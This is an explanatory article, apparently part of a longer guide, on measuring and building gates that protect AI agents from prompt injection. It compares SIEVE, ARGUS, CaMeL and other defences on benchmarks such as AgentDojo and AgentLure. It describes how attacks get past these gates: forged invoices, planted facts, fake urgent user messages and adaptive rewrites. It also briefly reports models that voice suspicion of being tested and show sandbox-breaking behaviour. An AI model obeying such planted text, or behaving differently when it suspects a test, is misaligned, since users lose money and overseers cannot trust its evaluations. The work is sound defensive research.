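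5. The second layer gives the call a score. It blocks the call at 0.5 or below, approves it at 0.8 or above, and asks the user in between.

If the electricity company's system supplied the payee and the amount as separate fields, code could check the genuine payment completely. But most bills are free text, so the code would mark that payment as unresolved. If the assistant then proposed the service charge, the code would mark it as a deviation, because the plan contains one payment and that payment has already run. If the assistant proposed the service charge first, it would fit the plan's only payment step, so the code would mark it as unresolved too. In either order, the second layer would have to judge both payments.

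The score is

0.1 × relevance + 0.7 × causal need + 0.1 × source + 0.1 × (1 − risk).

Relevance measures how similar the user's request is to the reason the assistant gives for the call. Causal need is a language model's rating of whether the call is necessary for the task. Source is the reliability of the text the call is based on, and Liang and colleagues gave it a fixed value in their tests. Risk depends only on the tool and ranges from 0.1 for listing files to 1.0 for sending money.

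Suppose the assistant proposes to schedule a payment, which has a risk of 0.9. With a relevance of 0.8, a causal need of 0.9 and a source score of 0.4, the total is

0.08 + 0.63 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.76,

so the gate asks the manager.

Most of that total comes from the language model's rating. The prompt asks the model for a number from 1 to 10. If the program divides it by ten and the other values stay the same, the decisions are:

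| Model's rating | Total score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | Approve |
| 9 | 0.76 | Ask |
| 6 | 0.55 | Ask |
| 5 | 0.48 | Block |

A one-point difference decides whether the payment goes out without the manager seeing it. The model also reads extracts from the documents, so the attacker's text can influence its rating. Its prompt includes a rule that documents may supply facts but cannot authorise new goals, but this is another prompt rule with the weaknesses Shkolnikov describes. The attacker can also influence the relevance score, because an assistant misled by the bill will also write the reason for the payment.

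In tests with no attack present, the model in SIEVE still judged about 57% of the monitored actions, and ordinary code settled the rest. The full version needed 2.05 model judgements per task, compared with 3.60 for a version that sent every monitored action to the model.

### Where the two thresholds should be

A gate that can only answer or abstain needs one threshold, but a gate that can also ask needs two. Suppose an action has probability p of being what the user wants. Approving an unwanted action costs L, blocking a wanted one costs B, and asking costs k, assuming that the user always answers correctly. The expected cost is (1 − p)L for approving, pB for blocking and k for asking, so asking is cheapest when

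k/B < p < 1 − k/L.

This would give thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8 if blocking a wanted action were twice as bad as asking, and approving an unwanted one were five times as bad as asking. Five times is far too low for most payments. If a question costs the manager the equivalent of $1 and a fraudulent payment costs $500, the upper threshold should be 0.998.

This calculation needs a probability, and SIEVE's score isn't one. Liang and colleagues describe it as "an operational decision signal rather than as a calibrated probability of action safety". Raising the upper threshold to 0.998 would block or query almost everything. To choose a threshold for payments, the shop would have to collect proposed payments, record their scores and find out how many at each score level were legitimate.

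SIEVE uses the same two thresholds for every tool and accounts for danger only through the risk term. Sending money instead of reading a file lowers the score by 0.09, slightly more than a one-point drop in the model's rating would. SIEVE is therefore only slightly stricter with payments than with actions that change nothing.

### ARGUS: evidence for each action

Weng and colleagues' gate, ARGUS, resembles the support checks for sentences, but it sets suspicious text aside before checking support. It first extracts limits from the user's request, such as the type and scope of the task. As each document arrives, a small language-model agent divides it into passages and labels them benign or anomalous. In the electricity bill, the agent should label the amount due and the supplier's account as benign, and the service charge as anomalous because nothing the assistant has read from a reliable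 source supports the charge.

Before any action that changes something, another agent traces each argument of the action to the passages behind it. If an argument depends on anomalous text, ARGUS checks whether the benign passages alone entail it. It then compares the whole action with the limits from the request, and allows the action only if it passes both checks. In the example, ARGUS allows the payment to the supplier but blocks the service charge. The charge would fit a request to pay a bill, but only the anomalous line mentions the second account.

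ARGUS keeps passages labeled anomalous because, in early trials, many of them were harmless and deleting them all made the assistant worse at its tasks. When it refuses an action, it returns a hint, such as a suggestion to verify the payee, so that the assistant can try again with better evidence.

Both systems depend on models to interpret the bill. SIEVE's model rates how necessary the action is, while ARGUS's models have to find specific text that justifies it. ARGUS therefore leaves a record that the manager can check to see which line of the bill supplied the account number.

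### CaMeL: a plan that the bill can't change

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, relies less on interpretation. It builds on a design Willison proposed in 2023, as he explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). One model receives only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program. A second, quarantined model reads the documents but has no tools. For the electricity bill, the program would fetch the bill, have the quarantined model extract the account number and amount, and make one payment.

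The service charge can't add a second payment to this program, because the model that wrote the program never receives the bill. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the guarantee more exactly as one in which outside data may affect which planned branches the program takes but can't create new ones.

The attacker could still get the quarantined model to return the wrong account number, and the program would then make its one payment to the attacker. Willison's original design had this gap. CaMeL addresses it by tagging each value, and anything computed from it, with the value's origin. In Willison's example, the system may send an email without asking the user only if the recipient is already trusted. The shop could apply the same policy to payees, so that the program pays suppliers on its list but asks before paying an unfamiliar account number.

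The text in an action can be as dangerous as an account number. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a plan that reads a user's private notes and an email, has the quarantined model write a reply, and sends it. An instruction in the email can make that model quote the notes in the reply. Every tool call follows the plan, so only a policy on the data can prevent the leak. If the attacker can see refused requests and their arguments, even a refusal can reveal something about the notes.

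Policies on data also create work for the user. Willison quotes the CaMeL paper's admission that prompt injection is not fully solved, since people have to write and maintain the policies. Users may also tire of approving actions and start saying yes to everything. That would also undermine SIEVE's middle band, because the cost calculation above assumes the user answers correctly.

CaMeL works less well when the user lets someone else choose the task. If the manager asks the assistant to do what Alice requested in her email, the planning model can't plan the task because it has no access to the email. Weng and colleagues argue that treating the email purely as data leaves the assistant with nothing to do. ARGUS and SIEVE would let the email determine the action, which makes them more useful here but also gives a forged email more influence.

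The guarantee also doesn't carry over automatically when agents delegate to one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL without data policies. A coordinating agent got job applicants' details from a database agent, had them summarised, and included the summary in a request to a notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as its user's instructions, so an instruction planted in the database added an unauthorised email to its plan. On a benchmark of multi-agent tasks, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when CaMeL protected each agent separately. None succeeded once the researchers sent instructions and data between agents through different channels.

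### AgentDojo and AgentLure

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test for agents with tools. It contains 97 user tasks across four simulated environments: an office workspace, Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each environment has its own set of attacker goals, such as sending the attacker as much money as possible. Pairing every task with every goal in the same environment gives 629 attack cases. Ordinary code then inspects the simulated accounts to determine whether the user's task and the attacker's goal succeeded. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because an attack that hijacked the agent might also hijack the judge.

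Weng and colleagues consider AgentDojo too easy for defences because its requests usually specify the action and its injected commands have little to do with the surrounding text. They classify it too strictly, since one of AgentDojo's examples asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, but their benchmark, AgentLure, tests the problem more thoroughly. It has 40 tasks whose details the agent must find in documents or other sources. Each task appears with eight types of attack, making 320 cases. Some attacks change an argument or invent a condition, and others put the malicious step in a stored memory, a message from another agent, an installed skill or a workflow.

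These are the main results, with the rates before and after adding each defence:

| Defence | Benchmark and model | Attack success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIEVE | AgentLure, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.1% → 5.9% | 100% → 97.5% |
| ARGUS | AgentLure, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.1% → 9.7% | 100% → 90.0% |
| ARGUS | AgentLure, GPT-4o mini | 28.8% → 3.8% | 92.5% → 87.5% |
| SIEVE | AgentDojo, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% → 0.3% | 89.7% → 87.6% |
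| ARGUS | AgentDojo, GPT-4o mini | 38.1% → 5.0% | 65.0% → 69.0% |
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.5% → 0.0% | 61.9% → 30.9% |

For SIEVE and ARGUS, the last column is clean utility. Liang and colleagues produced the results in the first, second and fourth rows, and Weng and colleagues produced those in the third and fifth. The CaMeL figures come from *Twin Agent* (2026), which allowed CaMeL's planner three attempts instead of the usual ten, so CaMeL might have completed more tasks with its normal settings. Neither Liang's nor Weng's team tested CaMeL on AgentLure.

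Only the first two rows compare SIEVE and ARGUS directly. SIEVE let through 19 of the 320 attacks, and ARGUS let through 31. SIEVE also completed 39 of the 40 ordinary tasks, compared with 36 for ARGUS. These results favour SIEVE, but three tasks is a small difference, and the team that designed SIEVE ran the comparison.

Before SIEVE was applied, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 12.0% of the time, averaged over four ways of wording the attack. Three of the wordings succeeded less than 3% of the time even with no defence, so they are weak tests of SIEVE. The fourth, which presents the command as an urgent message from the user, is a better test. SIEVE reduced its success rate from 41.3% to 0.8%.

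The user's task can still fail when a defence stops the attack. On AgentLure, SIEVE's agent completed 97.5% of tasks with no attack but only 43.8% with one, and ARGUS's agent in Weng and colleagues' test fell from 87.5% to 34.1%. Under attack, the agents without a defence did only slightly better, at 47.5% and 38.4% respectively. An attacker who only wants to stop the bill being paid may therefore often succeed.

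### What each part contributes

Of SIEVE's four signals, the model's rating matters most. When Liang and colleagues removed it and raised the other weights to compensate, the success rate of the urgent-message attack on AgentDojo rose from 0.5% to 5.0%, and the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 82.5% to 66.5%. Removing any of the other three signals also let more attacks through, but the effect was much smaller.

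ARGUS depends most on its labels. When Weng and colleagues treated every document as benign, the attack success rate on AgentLure rose from 3.8% to 25.0%, close to the 28.8% with no defence. It rose to 11.2% without the entailment check, 8.1% without the limits extracted from the request, and 7.5% without tracing the arguments. The labels also cause some of the false refusals, since clean utility was 95.0% without them and 87.5% with them.

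CaMeL's data policies account for most of its lost utility. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks with four recent models. With no attack present, CaMeL completed 4 to 6 tasks with the policies on and 13 to 17 with them off. Better models alone don't seem to remove this loss, since Claude Opus 4.8 completed 16 tasks without the policies and 6 with them.

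*SPA* (2026), which describes another system that fixes its plan first, measured how much such policies add to security. With the plan alone, 4 of 949 attacks on AgentDojo succeeded. Tracking where the data came from stopped those 4, but reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. In most of the lost cases, the policy refused to let text from one tool become an argument for a more sensitive one, which is necessary for paying a bill. A shop that loses money with every successful attack might still accept the lower completion rate, but it would need people to handle the refused tasks.

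Both AgentLure papers also tested attacks revised for the particular defence. For SIEVE, a language model rewrote each attack once, using the scoring policy and a record of how SIEVE had handled the original. The attack success rate rose from 5.9% to 7.5%. For ARGUS, the benchmark's developers rewrote each attack with full knowledge of the system, and the rate rose from 3.8% to 5.9%. Most of that increase came from messages between agents, where the rate rose from 2.5% to 15.0%. Neither test let the attacker keep revising after seeing the new result, as a real attacker might.

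### When the attacker supplies all the evidence

Liang and colleagues found that all 19 AgentLure attacks that beat SIEVE had the same cause. The user had asked the agent to follow instructions in an outside source, and the attacker had completely replaced the legitimate instructions. In one case, the user asked the agent to carry out the action item in a calendar event called "Introductory Meeting". The only instruction left in the event was to share a budget file with an outsider. SIEVE approved the action because the event matched the request and the agent had no other version to compare it with.

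Weng and colleagues report a similar failure, in which a forged invoice listed the attacker's account as the only payee. ARGUS correctly traced the payment to the invoice, but the invoice was false. The service charge is easier to catch because the rest of the bill is genuine. A complete forgery would look the same to the gate as a true document, which is the problem Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe. Asking the manager may not help either, since they may not know the supplier's account number. Both teams conclude that the gate needs evidence from outside the document, such as a signed record.

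### Approval kept outside the documents

*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tests a gate that gets its evidence of approval from a separate record. The agents in the study help run computer networks. An operator gives the agent a task along with a ticket, log or chat message, and the agent chooses one tool. Reading a log is fairly harmless, but changing a device's configuration can cause an outage. The attacks put commands or false claims of approval in the ticket, log or message.

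The benchmark has 130 scenarios: 40 ordinary tasks, 80 attacks and 10 configuration changes with genuine approval. Each ran on three small open models, which gives 240 attack runs and 30 approved changes:

| Defence | Unsafe actions under attack | Approved changes made |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 30 of 30 |
| Warning in the prompt | 25.6% | 30 of 30 |
| Warning repeated after the document | 21.7% | not tested |
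| Markers around the document | 18.3% | not tested |
| Second model call that doesn't see the document | 10.0% | not tested |
| Ban on configuration changes | 5.0% | 0 of 30 |
| Gate using the approval record | 0% | 30 of 30 |

The ban worked well against attacks, but it also blocked every legitimate change. All 12 of the remaining unsafe actions revealed the layout of the internal network. The ban did not prevent these because the agent could reveal the layout without changing any configuration.

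The defences that rely on a model's judgement worked much better with some models than others. Adding a second model call reduced unsafe actions to 0% for Llama 3.1 8B but only to 28.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. In that call, the model was not given the attacker's text, but it was not given the approval record either, so it could not verify whether a change had approval.

The successful gate is ordinary code. It allows a configuration change only if a trusted record contains an approval and a change number, the maintenance period is open, and the tool, device and exact change match the record. Otherwise it substitutes a safe action, such as fetching logs. A claim in a ticket that a manager has approved the change has no effect, because the gate never takes approval from a ticket.

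From zero unsafe actions in 240 runs, Shayoni and colleagues calculate a 95% upper limit of 1.58% on the rate of unsafe actions. That calculation treats the runs as independent, although they came from 80 scenarios, each run on three models. The limit also matters less than the assumption that attackers could not alter the approval record. None of the attacks had a valid approval in that record, so code that worked as described had to block every unapproved change. In a separate test, the code accepted all 10 valid records and rejected all 90 with a wrong device, an expired maintenance period or another mismatch, which supports the claim that it worked.

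The shop could protect its payments in the same way by keeping a list of suppliers, their account numbers and the amounts it expects to owe. Code could then approve the electricity payment and block the service charge without interpreting the bill. It would also block a forged invoice with a new account number. But someone has to keep the list up to date and make sure the assistant can't edit it after reading an email about a supplier's "new bank details". NetInjectBench's 30 approved changes all had complete and correct records, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often such a gate would block a legitimate payment because nobody had yet added the supplier to the list.

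## How is a gate's effectiveness measured?

The gate that checked an approval record let through no unsafe actions in 240 attacked runs, but no attacker in that test could alter the record. Every block rate depends on what the testers tried and what they counted. A company that offers the shop a gate that "blocks 99% of prompt injections" may have tested it against 100 attacks or 100,000, and the attackers may have stopped after one attempt or kept trying.

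### Which runs a test needs

The shop's engineers need questions that the manual answers and questions that it doesn't, each with and without an attack. Suppose the manual covers ordinary goods but doesn't mention gift cards, and a planted page gives 90 days for both:

| Question | No attack | Planted page present |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goods | The right answer is 30 days. Withholding it is a false refusal. | The right answer is still 30 days. Answering 90 is a successful attack, and withholding leaves the customer without an answer. |
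| Gift cards | The assistant should abstain, since any figure would lack support. | The assistant should abstain. Answering 90 is a successful attack. |

Testers who count only successful attacks miss the answers that a gate withholds under attack. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, measured how large that loss can be. They compared PromptGuard, a filter that discards any document it flags, with an agent that they had trained to ignore injected instructions and carry on with the user's task. Both used the small model Qwen3-4B on AgentDojo, the benchmark for agents with tools. These are the results for one of the attacks:

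| Defence | Attack success rate | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 31.9% | 61.9% |
| PromptGuard | 0.2% | 16.2% | 63.9% |
| Trained agent | 1.4% | 58.1% | 64.9% |

PromptGuard had the lower attack success rate, with 1 success in 420 runs compared with 6. But it discarded information the agent needed along with the attack, so the agent completed 68 tasks instead of 244. This loss does not show up in the clean runs, presumably because PromptGuard found little to discard in them. Its block rate also depended heavily on the attack, with attack success rates ranging from 0% to 31.2% across five attacks on the same model.

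Engineers should set the gate's threshold and decide what counts as a successful attack before they look at any results. The choice of counting rule alone changed Leong's deletion rate more than sixteenfold.

### Strategies that understand nothing

A target fixed in advance can still be too easy. Aggarwal required beforehand that a model trained to decline unanswerable questions score more than +42. The evaluation contained 216 unanswerable questions and 72 answerable ones, and a program that declined every question would have scored +50. Aggarwal had chosen the target using a collection with a different mix of questions.

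The mix of answerable and unanswerable items affects a score calculated as the percentage of items handled correctly minus the percentage handled wrongly. A program that declines everything scores 75 − 25 = 50 on Aggarwal's mix, but would score 0 if half the items were answerable.

Aggarwal's main measure avoids this problem. It is the share of unanswerable items the model declines minus the share of answerable items it declines. A program that declines everything scores 0, and so does one that answers everything. But in three of Aggarwal's test sets, every unanswerable item contained the word "will" and no answerable one did, so a program that declined any question containing "will" would have scored 100. On another set, where the answerable questions also contained the word, the trained model declined only 2 of 72, so it had evidently learnt more than to look for "will". The three original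 sets could not have shown this.

The shop's test has a similar weakness if every question is about ordinary goods. A gate that replaced each draft with "You have 30 days" would pass every run, with or without an attack. The test would catch this only if it included questions about sale items or gift cards. Running a few such strategies through the test takes little effort, and a real gate should score higher than all of them.

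### Who or what judges success

Ordinary code can check whether an agent sent money to the wrong account, but it can also score a reply incorrectly. Aggarwal asked each model to put its choice after a particular label, and many models used a different label. A strict program ignored those replies and a more lenient one accepted them, which changed some individual results by up to 100 percentage points. Aggarwal reported the results from both programs for every model.

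Free text usually needs a person or a language model as the judge, and the judge's mistakes matter most when attacks rarely succeed. Suppose a judge recognises 97% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 3% of failed ones as successes. If 1% of attacks really succeed, the reported rate is

0.97 × 1% + 0.03 × 99% = 3.9%,

and three-quarters of the reported successes never happened. A judge that tends to overlook successes makes a gate look better than it is. If engineers know the share s of successes that the judge recognises and the share f of failures that it miscounts, they can recover the true rate from the measured rate m as (m − f)/(s − f). They have to compare the judge with people on both kinds of run to get those two numbers, because a single agreement rate doesn't reveal which way the errors go.

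In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) limited the judge's role in their own benchmark. Code checks exact values such as amounts and recipients. Where the wording matters, code extracts the relevant field, and a language model answers one yes-or-no question about it without seeing the rest of the run. People who checked a sample agreed with 97.2% of the automatic scores. The remaining disagreement makes a difference of one or two percentage points between defences hard to interpret where the model did the judging.

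### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed attack is text written in advance and used unchanged against every defence. An adaptive attacker revises the text for each defence. He et al. point out that researchers use "adaptive" both for knowing how the defence works and for trying repeatedly while watching what the agent does. A test may allow the attacker only one of these abilities.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that published defences with near-zero reported attack success failed against attackers who adapted to them.

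He and colleagues tested their own defence and two earlier ones, Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD, with both kinds of attack. All three are trained into the model. A task pair combines a user's task with an attacker's goal:

| Model | Defence | Average over five fixed attacks, 420 task pairs each | Up to 248 revised attempts, 40 task pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 0.8% | 12.5% |
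| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 0.4% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 0.5% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 0.5% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE | 2.2% | 10.0% |

Tests with fixed attacks did not show whether SecOPD or PIPETTE worked better on Qwen3.6-27B. With revised attacks, SecOPD failed on 12 of the 40 task pairs and PIPETTE failed on 2.

Adaptation explains only part of the increase from one column to the next, because He and colleagues chose the 40 task pairs on which fixed attacks had already hijacked an undefended model. The last column is therefore a stress test, not an estimate of the rate on ordinary tasks. However, the model that revised the attacks had only four billion parameters and no instructions specific to PIPETTE. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker with a stronger model or a larger budget might succeed more often.

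### One attempt and many

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For a gate that fails 0.1% of the time, 100 attempts give 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. A thousand attempts give 63%.

Measured rates can be far from those this formula predicts. *PISmith* (2026), which presents an automated method for testing defences, reports an attack success rate against GPT-5 nano of 24% with one attempt and 38% with ten. If the attempts were independent, the rate with ten would have been 94%. It was lower probably because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. For example, if 40% of tasks were vulnerable and each attempt on those worked 60% of the time, one attempt would succeed on 24% of all tasks and ten attempts on about 40%.

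A low average can therefore describe two very different gates. In a test of 1,000 tasks with an average attack success rate of 0.1%, every task might have a 0.1% chance of being broken on each attempt, in which case 100 attempts at each would break about 95 tasks. Alternatively, one task might be broken every time and the other 999 never. The second gate looks much better after 100 attempts, but anyone who finds the weak task can exploit it whenever they like. If attackers learn from their failures, p rises and they may do better than the formula predicts. The only way to know how a gate holds up under repeated attempts is to measure attack success after one attempt and after many.

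AI companies publish some results of this kind in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation in the card. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an external injection benchmark from Gray Swan. These statements rank models, but a buyer needs an attack success rate and a number of attempts to calculate the risk.

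Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, quotes such a rate from the June card: 0.41% success for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. The 0.41% could be the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, in which case it already includes the effect of repetition. It could also be the share of single attempts that worked. In that case, 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 56% of the time, compared with 99% for Opus 4.8, so a fivefold advantage on one attempt would shrink to less than twofold.

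Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as a coding and computer-use agent without the additional safeguards it applies in production, so those results describe the model without a gate. The newer Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that resists injections because it suspects a test could do worse in a shop, while a gate made of ordinary code would behave the same in the test and the shop.

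### When more attacks made a weaker defence

Vendors also advertise how many attacks they used to harden a product. He and colleagues tested whether a larger collection produces a more robust agent:

1. An automated attack program tried 560 practice task pairs against an undefended model, and the researchers kept every injection that worked.
2. They trained the model on those injections, so that it would learn to ignore them.
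3. They attacked the trained model on the 40 AgentDojo task pairs, using three methods absent from the training, and recorded the highest of the three success rates.

They did this with two attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on two models. They also used two kinds of training, in which the model either copied correct actions or earned a reward for finishing the user's task safely:

| Model and training | Attacks collected: RL-Hammer / PISmith | Highest success rate afterwards: RL-Hammer / PISmith |
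|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rewards | 4,282 / 7,132 | 27.5% / 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, copying | 4,282 / 7,132 | 15.0% / 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewards | 1,671 / 1,783 | 25.0% / 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, copying | 1,671 / 1,783 | 15.0% / 20.0% |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four tests. But with 40 task pairs, two of those gaps are differences of only one and two pairs. The largest gap is 19 successes against 11. Treating the two groups as if they were separate samples gives a 95% interval for the difference of about −1 to 41 percentage points, which just includes zero. The experiment is good evidence that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a stronger defence, but only weak evidence that it makes the defence worse.

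He and colleagues attribute the result at least partly to repetition. An attack program that has found one working trick gains little by finding another, so it rewords the same trick for more tasks. Both programs had a mechanism to encourage variety, but it responded to differences in wording. To measure variety of technique, the researchers had one language model describe how each successful attack worked, reduced the descriptions to a set of basic techniques, and had another model rate how fully those techniques explained attacks that the program had never produced. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for RL-Hammer's techniques levelled off at about 0.20 for Qwen3-4B, and PISmith's score stopped improving after about the first fifth of the run.

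They then built an attack program that earned an extra reward for successful attacks that its existing list of techniques didn't explain. Its collections were the largest, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B and 2,112 on Llama. Agents trained on them had the strongest defence in all four tests, with highest attack success rates between 2.5% and 20%. The size of PISmith's collections therefore doesn't explain why agents trained on them were weaker. Narrow variety is a plausible cause, though He and colleagues don't claim it is the only one, and the collections also differed in how the programs sampled them. No one has checked the model that rated the techniques against human judgment, and the new program had trained on that model's ratings.

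Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* sensibly advises buyers to ask how many distinct techniques a vendor tested. A count of successful attacks could include thousands of copies of the same attack.

### Attacks on the task already in progress

Zhang and colleagues built their benchmark around attacks that corrupt the task the user asked for, whereas in most older tests the attacker tries to make the agent do something the user never asked for. In one example, an online marketplace asks its agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to take the refund from the order record, where the authorised amount is $899.99. The buyer's evidence gives the amount as $1,074.99. An agent that refunds the larger sum has used the correct tool for the requested task but entered the wrong amount.

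Zhang and colleagues count planted text as an injection if it is meant to influence a decision that its source isn't entitled to make, whether or not it contains a command. Under this definition, the web page that states 90 days is an attack on the shop's assistant if the shop has named its manual as the source for return periods. If the marketplace had asked only what reason the buyer gave, a false reason would be misinformation, not an injection, because the buyer is the proper source for that answer.

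Even people find this boundary hard to draw. Two reviewers checked 111 draft cases against three conditions for a valid case. They agreed least often, 84.7% of the time, on whether the user's request settled the decision against the attacker. The researchers revised or dropped the disputed cases and kept 90, set in a company office, a software project and a marketplace.

Within each case, the harmful outcome stays the same while the planted text argues for it in up to six ways. It may demand the outcome directly, or misstate a rule, a consequence, the available options, the meaning of a displayed value, or the current facts. Five models each ran the 90 tasks without an attack, and then 1,433 attacked versions, under every defence. These are averages over the models:

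| Defence | All attacks | Direct demands | Misread values | False current facts | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| User's request repeated | 10.4% | 6.3% | 7.4% | 15.8% | 98.5% |
| DRIFT's text filter | 6.6% | 2.4% | 9.5% | 12.1% | 98.0% |
| Progent | 15.4% | 12.4% | 13.2% | 18.1% | 74.9% |
| ARGUS | 9.8% | 8.1% | 7.6% | 12.3% | 78.9% |
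| CaMeL | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 13.3% |

The benchmark reveals a weakness in DRIFT's filter, which removes suspicious text from tool results, that a test made up only of direct demands would miss. Direct demands succeeded against the filter 2.4% of the time, while false facts succeeded five times as often. On the two models whose runs the researchers examined closely, the filter completely removed 78% to 85% of the direct demands but only 26% to 34% of the misread values and false facts.

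Progent checks each tool call against a policy written for the task. On the same two models, it blocked 8 of the 116 harmful calls that the agents attempted. A policy that permits refunds gives Progent little basis for rejecting a refund with the wrong amount, unless the policy also specifies where the amount must come from.

CaMeL's 1.3% is the best result against attacks, but it completed only 13.3% of tasks without an attack, so some of its apparent protection may come from failing tasks before an attack could take effect. Zhang and colleagues wrote CaMeL's data policies themselves, and it might have completed more tasks with different ones.

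In the benchmark, the user's request always establishes what should settle the decision, which makes that part of the problem easier than it is in practice. Customers rarely do this, so a shop would have to put the rule in its own configuration. The attacks were also limited, because the researchers didn't revise them against the defences in the table. They did rewrite attacks to evade a separate detector, and found the same gap between direct demands and false facts.

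### Figures to demand

Before believing a claimed block rate, a buyer should ask for:

- the number of attacks tried and the number that succeeded, with and without the gate, since even no successes in 300 independent attempts is compatible with a true rate of 1%
- the share of tasks completed with no attack and under attack
- the share of answerable questions withheld and of unanswerable ones answered
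- the score that a gate blocking everything would get on the same test
- the success rate after one attempt and after several hundred, for an attacker who knows the defence and can revise
- the number of distinct techniques, with separate results for commands and planted facts
- the date on which the testers fixed the threshold and the counting rule, and the judge's error rates for successful and failed attacks

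## What does a gate cost in refused answers, and can refusal be provoked?

A buyer who has all these figures still has to choose a threshold, and every choice exchanges one kind of error for another. Suppose the shop's assistant drafts 1,000 answers, 900 of them right and 100 wrong, and the engineers count what the gate would do at three thresholds. The last three columns give the total cost if a wrong answer does as much harm as a false refusal, 5 times as much, or 50 times as much:

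| Threshold | Wrong answers released | Right answers withheld | Cost at equal harm | Cost at 5 times | Cost at 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 220 | 2,020 |
| 0.8 | 15 | 90 | 105 | 165 | 840 |
| 0.95 | 4 | 300 | 304 | 320 | 500 |

Each threshold results in the least total harm in one column. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 stops 25 more wrong answers but withholds 70 more right ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than 2.8 times as much harm as a false refusal. Raising it again to 0.95 stops only 11 more wrong answers and withholds another 210 right ones, so a wrong answer would have to do more than 19 times as much harm as a false refusal. Unlike calculating a threshold from the harms alone, this method doesn't need well-calibrated confidence, but it does depend on how often drafts are wrong. If an attack tripled the number of wrong drafts and the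 gate caught the same share of them, the two ratios would fall to about 0.9 and 6.4.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives real figures for a similar choice. Claude Code is a coding agent, and a classifier reviews its riskier actions. A quick first stage tends to block, and a slower second stage rechecks whatever the first one flags. The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With both stages, it wrongly blocked 0.4% and missed 17%. The 17% comes from only 52 real dangerous actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

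If 10 actions in 10,000 were dangerous, removing the second stage would stop about one more dangerous action but would falsely block about 810 more safe ones. Anthropic can accept the higher miss rate more easily if the alternative is an agent with no checks, and it advises against replacing careful human review of critical systems with the classifier. A false block also does little harm here because the agent usually finds another way to do the task, whereas a customer who gets no answer may leave.

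### A gate that stopped every injected decision

*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error in a system that divides work among four language-model agents. The first agent reads a business request, such as one for access to a computer system, and lists its requirements, each with an exact quote and a condition that code can test. Code signs the list so that any later change is detectable. Two workers propose settings, a fourth agent combines them into a decision, and code checks that decision against the list. A decision that fails gets one repair, and if it fails again, the system makes no decision.

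The signature protected against unsafe decisions, meaning ones that broke a requirement. None of the 120 runs in which the researchers altered the list on its way between agents ended in one. But none ended in any decision, so an attacker who only wanted to stop the work would have succeeded every time.

A signature can't help if the list is already wrong when the code signs it. When the researchers added one hostile line to the request before the first agent read it, the rate of unsafe decisions rose from 14.6% to 37.5% with Qwen3-8B, from 11.1% to 63.9% with gpt-oss-20b, and from 16.7% to 97.2% with gemma-4-12b.

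They then wrote a gate in ordinary code that inspects the list before signing. Among other checks, it refuses if a quote doesn't come from the user's text, if a mandatory item quotes no word such as "must", or if the list leaves out a sentence that contains such a word. They applied it to 240 recorded runs, half of them with the hostile line. The gate never changes the list, so each run either continues as recorded or ends there, and no new model calls were needed.

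| | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b | gemma-4-12b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe decisions under injection | 37.5% → 0% | 63.9% → 0% | 97.2% → 0% |
| Benign requests refused | 22 of 48 (45.8%) | 4 of 36 (11.1%) | 8 of 36 (22.2%) |
| Refused, but would have ended in an unsafe decision | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| Refused, but would have ended without a decision anyway | 11 | 0 | 2 |
| Refused, but would have ended in a correct decision | 4 | 1 | 0 |

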